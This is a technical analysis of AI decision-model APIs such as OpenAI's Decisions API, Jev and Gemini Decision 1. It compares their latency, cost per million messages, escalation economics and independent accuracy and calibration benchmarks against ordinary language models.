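ComputeSDK's benchmark page *OpenAI (Direct)* gives a rough idea of how the time in a call is divided. Finding the server and opening an encrypted connection took about 8 milliseconds. The first byte of the reply arrived 485 milliseconds later, and the first token 382 milliseconds after that. On a connection that was already open, the first token came after 643 milliseconds, and the rest followed at 47 tokens a second. These figures are only an illustration, because the tested model may not have been Luna and the description under the OpenAI heading mentions Anthropic's API.

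With these numbers, the wait for a reply of n tokens is

wait = 0.643 + (n − 1) / 47 seconds

A model takes 0.83 seconds to generate a 10-token label, or 7.2 seconds if it first generates 300 reasoning tokens. Stopping after the first 0.643 seconds would be 1.3 times as fast as generating the label alone and 11 times as fast as generating it after reasoning. The speedup depends mostly on how much the old call reasoned, so a developer who had already turned reasoning off shouldn't expect close to a tenfold speedup.

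The reported 150 milliseconds is also well below 643 milliseconds, so skipping generation can't fully explain the speed. Either Luna starts answering much sooner than the benchmarked model, or OpenAI runs decision requests on a faster path than text requests.

OpenAI also sells an Ultrafast mode, which reduces the time between generated tokens. For GPT-6.2 Sol, it costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times the standard rate after that, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. The mode helps with long reasoning but does little for a one-word label, where most of the wait comes before the first token.

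Distance from the server can cancel much of the time saved. A new encrypted connection usually takes two round trips to set up, and the request takes a third. The benchmark's test machine must have been very close to the server, because opening the basic connection took 1.3 milliseconds. If a round trip takes 150 milliseconds, a request over a new connection has 450 milliseconds of network delay, three times the API's reported response time. Keeping the connection open between requests cuts that delay to 150 milliseconds.

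### How other decision models compare

TrustList's *Gemini Decision 1* reports Google's figures for the model's response time: 150 to 250 milliseconds from end to end, including a median of 50 to 100 milliseconds for the model's own computation. If both ranges describe typical requests, more than half of the wait happens outside the model. The figures apply to inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, although the model accepts 256,000. Similarly, Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, advertise 1,000 questions in one pass, but Google's claim of a nearly flat response time covers only the first hundred.

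Jevals, an outsider, tested Jev and six language models in September and reports the median times in *What is Jev?* (2026).

| Model | Wait | Source of the figure | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Decisions API | About 150 ms | OpenAI | Not given |
| Gemini Decision 1 | 150 to 250 ms | Google | End to end, inputs up to 16,000 tokens |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 440 to 480 ms | Jevals | Median on Jevals' test questions |
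| Six language models | 530 to 2,210 ms | Jevals | Median on Jevals' test questions |

The first two figures in the table come from the sellers, while the third comes from a tester whose measurement also included network delay. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's service is three times as fast as Jev. A tester in a different city might have measured 300 or 600 milliseconds for Jev.

The comparison within Jevals' own tests is more reliable, and it shows a much smaller advantage for decision models than the tenfold one OpenAI claims. Jev was about five times faster than the slowest language model but only 50 to 90 milliseconds faster than the fastest. On a sample support ticket with four questions, Jev took 0.45 seconds and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38, about three times as long.

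In an afternoon, a developer can measure how much time the switch would save in one application by sending the same few hundred inputs to the Decisions API and the language model, alternating between them, from the server that will run the program. The p95 response time is worth recording along with the median.

### Choices that follow one another

If an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each depending on the last, cutting the time per choice from 1.5 seconds to 0.15 reduces the total wait from 30 seconds to 3. A user might not mind an extra 1.35 seconds for a single choice, but will notice an extra 27 seconds over all 20.

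A longer chain of choices is also more likely to include a slow response. If slow responses occur independently, about 64% of chains of 20 choices include at least one that exceeds the p95 latency. Based on Sierra's figure, such a response might take a third of a second, whereas a slow response from a reasoning model can take many seconds.

The gain is smaller when the choices don't depend on each other, because the program can send 20 language-model calls at once and wait only for the slowest, or request all 20 labels in one call. The gain also shrinks when the agent does other things between choices. If each of the 20 steps includes five seconds of searching or running code, making the choices ten times faster cuts the whole task from 130 seconds to 103, a 21% reduction.

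### The price of a million messages

According to Willison, OpenAI's Decisions API costs 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Through the Responses API, OpenAI charges the same input price for Luna, plus 50 cents per million output tokens, including reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger model, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, each cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

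Suppose a company classifies a million messages, each 500 tokens long including the question. That makes 500 million input tokens. A 10-token answer to each message adds 10 million output tokens, and 300 reasoning tokens per message add 300 million more.

| Method | Input | Output | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | $21 | $0 | $21 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
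| Luna, 10-token answer | $50 | $5 | $55 |
| Luna, 300 reasoning tokens and answer | $50 | $155 | $205 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 10-token answer | $1,000 | $100 | $1,100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 300 reasoning tokens and answer | $1,000 | $3,100 | $4,100 |

The rows for Jev and Google are approximate, since each company's models divide text into tokens differently.

A company that moves from GPT-6.1 Sol with short answers to the Decisions API saves $1,050 per million messages, but it would have saved $1,045 of that by making ordinary calls to Luna. A company that starts from Luna with reasoning saves $155, of which $150 comes from turning off the reasoning. In both cases, the API itself saves $5 per million messages. A shop that gets 1,000 messages a day would need nearly three years to save $5, so speed or the confidence scores are better reasons to switch than money.

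Ramp's 30% saving is consistent with this. If its prompts stayed the same length, that saving at Luna's prices implies that its earlier calls produced about 43 output tokens for every 500 input tokens, so they can't have involved much reasoning. Sierra's 90% saving would require about 900 output tokens for every 500 input tokens if its previous model had been Luna. It seems more likely that Sierra had been using a more expensive model.

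For work that can wait, such as sorting yesterday's messages overnight, the ordinary call is cheaper than the Decisions API unless the API has discounts similar to Luna's. OpenAI takes 40% off Luna's token prices for eligible background requests with an eight-hour completion window, which reduces the $55 to $33. Flex, an older discount tier that OpenAI is winding down, halves the $55 to $27.50.

A decision model isn't always the cheapest option, either. In Jevals' figures, a thousand decisions cost 2.9 to 4.3 cents with Jev and between 2.3 cents and $1.50 with the six language models, so at least one language model was cheaper than Jev. Jev's costs correspond to inputs of about 700 to 1,000 tokens per decision at its price. With OpenAI's API, the same inputs would cost roughly 7 to 10 cents per thousand decisions, three to four times as much as with the cheapest language model in the test.

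OpenAI charges 10% more to keep data in one region through its regional endpoints, for models released since 5 March 2026. Luna is one of them, so the million messages would cost $55 instead of $50.

### Several questions and repeated input

Combining all the questions about a message in one request means paying for the message only once. For a million 500-token messages with six 40-token questions each, combined requests cost $74 and separate requests cost $324.

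An ordinary Luna call can also answer six questions at once, so this saving isn't specific to decision models. At 10 tokens per answer, the input costs $74 and the output $30, for a total of $104. The gap with the Decisions API is wider than for a single question because the output grows with each answer, but combining the questions saves far more than changing the API.

Caching also helps both methods. Luna's cached input costs 1 cent per million tokens instead of 10, and storing the text for 30 minutes costs 12.5 cents per million. Reading a text twice therefore costs 20 cents per million tokens without caching and 13.5 cents with it, so caching saves money from the second use. Storing the text for 12 hours costs 2.5 times the input price and saves money from the third use.

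Suppose every message follows the same 2,000-token refund policy. Without caching, a million requests contain 2.5 billion input tokens and cost $250. If every request reads the policy from the cache, the policy costs $20 and the messages cost $50, for a total of $70 plus a small storage charge. The equivalent Luna calls would cost $75.

Short inputs may get no caching discount. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing* puts the minimum for caching with the older GPT-5.6 models at about 1,000 input tokens. If the Decisions API has a similar minimum, the 500-token messages are too short to cache on their own. They are also all different, so there would be nothing to reuse.

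### What escalation adds to the bill

These sums assume that the program accepts every answer. With a threshold, it pays for a decision on every message and for a language-model call on the ones it escalates. If c is the cost of a decision, a the share of messages settled automatically and L the cost of a language-model call, the average cost per message is

c + (1 − a)L

Switching saves money if this is less than L, so a must be greater than c/L. The table applies the formula to a million messages, with decisions costing $50.

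| Model for escalated messages | No decision model | a = 0.8 | a = 0.4 | Share needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna, 10-token answer | $55 | $61 | $83 | 91% |
| Luna with 300 reasoning tokens | $205 | $91 | $173 | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 10-token answer | $1,100 | $270 | $710 | 5% |

Putting the Decisions API in front of GPT-6.1 Sol saves money even if it settles only one message in ten. It has to settle more than nine in ten to save money in front of Luna with short answers. Few developers would send unsettled messages to the same small model without reasoning, though, because the second answer is unlikely to be much better than the first.

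The formula somewhat overstates the saving because it uses the same L for every message. The hard messages that the program escalates tend to need more reasoning, and the company saves only what the language model would have cost on the easy ones. Suppose Luna averages $205 per million messages but needs only 100 reasoning tokens on each easy one, or $105 per million. If the Decisions API settles 40% of the messages, it avoids 0.4 × $105 = $42 of language-model calls and costs $50. The company loses $8, although the table shows a saving of $32.

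The waiting time follows the same formula. If a decision takes 0.15 seconds and a language-model call takes 1.5, the average wait is 0.45 seconds at a = 0.8 and 1.05 seconds at a = 0.4. An escalated message takes 1.65 seconds, which is 0.15 seconds longer than calling the language model directly.

When people handle the escalated cases, the API's price hardly matters. At $2 per review and a = 0.8, a million messages cost $400,000 in reviews and $50 in API fees. Settling one more percentage point of the messages automatically saves $20,000 in reviews, which is 400 times the API bill, not counting the cost of any extra mistakes.

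## What tests show about accuracy and confidence

Few outsiders have published tests of OpenAI's Decisions API. Hev mind's test covered search results, and Husain and Saha included the API when they compared six decision models on conversation logs. Most other tests cover Jev and its imitators, so they show how this kind of model tends to behave but don't measure how well OpenAI's performs.

### OpenAI's API on 100 conversations

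Husain and Saha tested six models on 100 logs from the apartment-leasing agent. People had already marked each log as passing or failing. A typical failure is a booking that didn't go through, or a customer the agent should have handed over to a human. The models were Jev 1.13, Perplexity's Decider, Cloudflare's Clef Flash, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, and OpenAI's model. Each used the same criteria to estimate the probability that a log contained a failure.

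OpenAI's scores separated the failing logs from the passing ones best, and its model had the highest F1 score. Of the models tested, including Jev, only OpenAI's, Perplexity's and d1-ultra had thresholds at which precision and recall both reached 80%.

This is a good result for OpenAI, since finding a mistake somewhere in a conversation is harder than sorting a ticket. But 100 logs from one agent is a small sample, and only some of them contain failures. If there were 40 failures and a model caught 32, its true recall could be from about 65% to 90%. The top three models could easily rank in a different order on another 100 logs.

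The ranking also doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 means 90%, because the best F1 a model can reach depends only on the order of its scores. The effect of tuning offers a hint, though. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (logs flagged + all failures)

Flagging one more log with a failure probability of p adds 2p to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. That raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. A calibrated model therefore gets its highest F1 with a threshold at half that score, which is between 0.4 and 0.5 for any model that meets both 80% minimums. Husain and Saha found that moving the threshold away from 0.50 helped the three qualifying models less than it helped d1 and Clef Flash. This could be because the three models' scores were about right near the middle of the scale, or because they gave hardly any scores there, in which case moving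 the threshold from 0.50 to 0.43 would change almost nothing.

### Whether the scores are always 0 or 1

When Google's model came out on 11 November, Willison (2026) wrote that Jev and OpenAI "both return 1.0 or 0.0 for yes/no questions". If that were true of every question, most of the advice about thresholds would be useless, because a program could never use the scores to identify uncertain cases.

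This isn't true of every question Jev answers. On 21 September, Jevals recorded Jev giving a probability of 0.89 that a customer with failed payouts needed a reply that day, and 0.23 that a coding agent needed a certain command for its task. The other four probabilities on the same page are 0.07, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98. Jevals used version 1.13.0 and TypeSafe has since released 1.14.0, so the model may have changed before Willison wrote his post. A simpler explanation for the difference is that he had mostly asked Jev easy questions.

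There is less evidence about OpenAI's scores. Willison got a 0.0 for his pelican photograph, but that was an easy question. Husain and Saha write that a developer still has to pick a threshold for OpenAI's model within the range that meets their minimums. If every score were 0 or 1, changing the threshold would not affect precision or recall, and OpenAI's advice to set thresholds on labeled examples would make little sense. So OpenAI's scores are probably very close to 0 or 1 on easy questions and somewhere in between on harder ones.

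Willison doesn't discuss rounding, which could make the scores look more extreme than they are. A score of 0.0 can stand for anything below 0.05 if OpenAI rounds to one decimal place, but only for values below 0.0005 if it rounds to three. A developer can check how scores are rounded by sending the API a hundred deliberately ambiguous questions and listing the distinct scores it returns. If they are all multiples of 0.1, a threshold of 0.97 has the same effect as one of 0.95, because the API returns everything from 0.95 up as 1.0.

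#### Gemini's more cautious numbers

Google's model gave less extreme answers. Willison sent it a video of a giant robot stomping around New York and asked four questions:

| Question | Probability of yes |
| --- | --- |
| Does the video have a dragon in it? | 0.050 |
| Does it have a robot in it? | 0.923 |
| Is it set in France? | 0.083 |
| Is it set in the USA? | 0.923 |

Neither Jev nor OpenAI accepts video, so he couldn't have asked them the same questions. He compared Gemini's performance on this clip with his general experience of the other two services.

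More cautious scores aren't necessarily better. A calibrated model that gives 0.923 to questions like the one about the robot should get about one in 13 of them wrong, and a good model probably does better than that when the robot in the video is enormous. The probabilities for the two questions about the setting are also slightly inconsistent, because they add up to 1.006, which leaves nothing for any other country.

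Choi and Yu advertise Google's decisions as "calibrated". In *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, Owen (2026) writes that nobody outside Google knows yet whether they are, and that four questions about one video can't settle it. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reports in *Google 杀入 Jev 核心赛道* that Gemini Decision 1 leads on five benchmarks and trails on two. This count doesn't show how large the leads were, or whether answers with a confidence score of 0.9 were right 90% of the time.

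#### What near-binary scores do to a threshold

If a model returned only 0.0 and 1.0, every threshold between them would give the same result, and no case would be uncertain enough to escalate. The Brier score would equal the error rate, because each squared difference would be either 0 or 1.

Labeled cases would help only a little. Suppose the lamp shop gets 300 messages with a score of 1.0, and 276 of them, or 92%, really report a double charge. The shop can correct the score to 0.92, but all 300 messages still get the same score. The program should then accept all of them at the 0.90 threshold for $20 mistakes, and send all of them to a person at the 0.99 threshold for $200 mistakes, which costs $600 at $2 per review.

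A second model makes the same 24 mistakes but gives lower scores to 60 of the messages, including 23 of the mistakes. Reviewing those 60 costs $120 and the one unreviewed mistake costs $200, for a total of $320. The two models are equally accurate, but the second is worth almost twice as much to the shop when mistakes are expensive.

Overconfidence also does more harm than underconfidence when a program acts on the scores. To compare the two, let a program act above a threshold t, gain 1 for each right action and lose t/(1 − t) for each wrong one, so that it breaks even at a probability of exactly t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an answer with a stated confidence of s that is right with frequency a is worth, on average,

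s + (1 − a) × ln(1 − s)

For answers that are right 90% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.90 gives 0.67. Stating 0.80 lowers this to 0.64, while stating 0.99 lowers it to 0.53. At exactly 1.0 the loss has no limit, because the program would act even where a mistake is ruinous. Jev made mistakes at 1.0 on Islam's banking messages.

Owen is mainly concerned about developers who switch providers. A program that checks whether a score equals 1.0 will treat Gemini's 0.92 as a no, and so will one with a casually chosen threshold of 0.95. Owen suggests searching the code for every place that compares a yes-no score with a fixed number. Because Google's interface is so close to Jev's, a program could easily run without errors after the switch and still make different decisions.

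### Decision models against language models

JevBench is the broadest comparison with ordinary language models. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) gives the results of version 1.2, in which the site put 534 questions, 220 of them hard, to 21 systems on 20 September. OpenAI's Decisions API didn't exist yet, but the test included GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of the model behind the API. Luna answered as a language model with its reasoning effort set to low.

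| System | Type | Accuracy score | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Language model, low reasoning | 97 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Language model | 96 | 97 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 90 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Language model | 90 | 68 |
| openjev-sglang | Open copy of Jev | 89 | 77 |
| SemIf | Open copy of Jev | 86 | 73 |

Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. GPT-5.6 Luna would rank above Jev on accuracy alone, but Jev came first overall and Luna 11th because the overall score gives speed and cost as much weight as accuracy and calibration.

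#### Hard questions

Jev got all 72 easy questions right, 99% of the standard ones and 94.5% of those that asked it to judge an answer. It got 74.1% of the hard questions right.

GPT-5.6 Luna did much better on these. The accuracy score is a weighted average in which the hard questions count for 30%. Luna scored 96.8, so even with perfect results on everything else, its share of right answers on the hard questions must have been at least

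(96.8 − 70) / 30 ≈ 0.89

Jev therefore got 57 of the 220 hard questions wrong, while Luna got at most 24 wrong. By the same calculation, DeepSeek got at least 85% right. With this many questions, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

This supports sending questions that need several steps to a language model, but it doesn't prove that reasoning made the difference, because Luna and DeepSeek may be stronger models than Jev. A cleaner test would give GPT-6 Luna the same hard questions twice, once through the Decisions API and once through the Responses API with reasoning on. Nobody seems to have published one. Ramp and Box report no loss of accuracy in roughly similar comparisons, but they tested their own routine work.

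A cascade could still have sent most of Jev's 57 wrong answers to Luna if Jev had given them low scores.

#### Calibration

DeepSeek's score of 97 and Luna's 90 show that a language model can produce well-calibrated probabilities without being sold as a decision model, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 68 shows that developers can't count on every language model to do so. Almeida's complaint about the confidence that language models report is therefore fair for some models but out of date for others.

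When Jev launched, it was unclear whether TypeSafe's two years of research had produced anything that outsiders couldn't rebuild in a week. The most accurate copy is one point behind Jev, but every ranked copy scored lower than Jev on calibration, and one scored only 37. The training therefore seems to have improved Jev's probabilities.

Small gaps between these scores mean little, however. Benchmark Heaven also tested classifier.dev, a service whose fast tier runs on Jev, and it scored 78 for calibration, while Jev itself scored 83. If the same model's score can vary by five points, the gaps between Jev and both openjev-sglang and Luna could be partly noise.

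None of this settles how well calibrated OpenAI's API is, since it runs on a newer model than the one in the test.

### Recognizing that information is missing

Zinner and his colleagues at the newsletter Future Shock tested five decision models in October: Jev, Microsoft's, Perplexity's and the two versions of Clef. They didn't test OpenAI's.

In one test, each model got a rule and some facts and had to assess whether the facts were enough to determine an answer. They were enough in 120 cases. Clef Flash was the best of the newer models at ranking these answerable cases above the unanswerable ones. But it scored all 120 below 0.5, the cutoff the team had chosen in advance, so a program using that cutoff would have treated them all as unanswerable.

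A lower cutoff, or a correction like Platt scaling, would probably rescue many of the 120 cases, since Clef Flash ranked them fairly well.

Jev marked only three of the 120 cases as answerable, and all three were. A program that relied on it would have escalated nearly every case. Jev also ranked the cases less reliably than any of the newer models did, so lowering the cutoff would help it less. The team didn't try other cutoffs, and some of Jev's results came from saved answers rather than a fresh run.

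The models did better when the program's list of options included one for rejecting the others. Zinner's team removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions and added "none of these". All four newer models picked that option every time, even when the team reversed the order of the options or gave them unfamiliar labels. The team notes that the questions were simple.

In the harder version, which had separate options for a missing answer and for missing information, the ordinary Clef recognized only four of 12 missing answers. The team also changed the examples and the other options between the two tests, so the extra option may not explain the result. Microsoft's model and Clef Flash scored 12 out of 12, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22%.

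Clef Flash called all 120 answerable cases unanswerable when it had to answer yes or no, but made no mistakes when it could choose from a list. The questions also differed, so the format may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who wants to catch incomplete messages should probably try "not enough information" as an option in a choice before writing a predicate.

### Asking the same thing in different words

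Bennett (2026), in *Decision model benchmark*, tested eight decision models on three tasks for Arize, a company that sells software for evaluating AI agents. The models had to spot made-up claims in generated text, grade the output of language models, and choose which tool or skill an agent should use. The leading models were close in accuracy but differed in speed, cost, where a team can run them, and how much their answers depended on the wording of the question. Most of them switched their answers when Bennett asked a question "the wrong way".

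Bennett published this on 7 October, the day after OpenAI's beta opened, and the result is about decision models as a group. It's still a good reason to test OpenAI's API for the same weakness, and the test needs no labeled data. The lamp shop can ask two opposite predicates in one request, such as "Did the shop charge this customer more than once?" and "Did the shop charge this customer only once?" If the message must fit one or the other, the two probabilities should add up to 1. If they are 0.80 and 0.60, the total is 0.40 too high, so at least one of them is off by 0.20 or more.

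The order of the options can matter even more than the wording. Benchmark Heaven reports that one small copy of Jev, based on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, was tested on yes-no questions about whether an answer was good. It scored 72% when "yes" was listed first and 21% when "no" was listed first. A model that always picked the first option would get two scores that add up to 100%. This model's scores add up to 93%, so it was mostly choosing by position.

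Zinner's result with reversed options suggests that the larger commercial models are steadier. A developer can check this by sending a few hundred old cases twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and comparing the probabilities. Cases where the preferred option changes are good candidates for escalation, regardless of their confidence scores.

### Decision models against existing rules

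Future Shock also based its test on a real task, putting the important stories at the top of its news queue. Zinner's team took 220 old stories, 79 of which its own process had marked as important, and counted how many of the 79 each ranking placed in the top half. In a follow-up on 17 October, it compared its current scoring rules with Jev 1.14 on 169 stories, 59 of them important, with 85 places in the top half.

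| Ranking | First test: found in top 110 of 220 | Follow-up: found in top 85 of 169 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order (expected) | About 40 of 79 | About 30 of 59 |
| Jev | 49 | 39 |
| Perplexity Decider | 56 | – |
| Two scores already stored in the pipeline | 57 and 64 | – |
| Current rules | – | 50 |

Jev was clearly better than a random order in both tests, but in the follow-up the rules found 11 more stories than Jev did. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the two lists overlapped, which can't be determined from the totals. If the rules found everything Jev found plus 11 more, luck alone would produce a lead this lopsided about once in 1,000 tests. If the lists overlapped as little as possible, the rules found 20 stories that Jev missed and Jev found nine that the rules missed, and luck alone would produce a gap like that about once in 16 tests.

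The labels are a bigger problem than luck. They came from Future Shock's earlier editorial decisions and, in the first test, partly from an automated process, so the tests measure how well each ranking agrees with the newsletter's past choices. That favors rules the same people wrote. A good story that the editors had overlooked counted as a mistake if Jev ranked it near the top. The stored score that found 64 stories may also have used information that the models were not given. The follow-up left out 51 stories that had more than one source.

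Any company that tests OpenAI's API against its own records faces the same problem with labels. The labels on a help desk's old tickets, for example, are biased toward whatever method sorted them. The fairest remedy is to have someone relabel the cases where the old method and the API disagree, without knowing which method gave which answer. In the follow-up, that would have meant reading between 11 and 29 of the 59 important stories, plus the stories that only one ranking had promoted.
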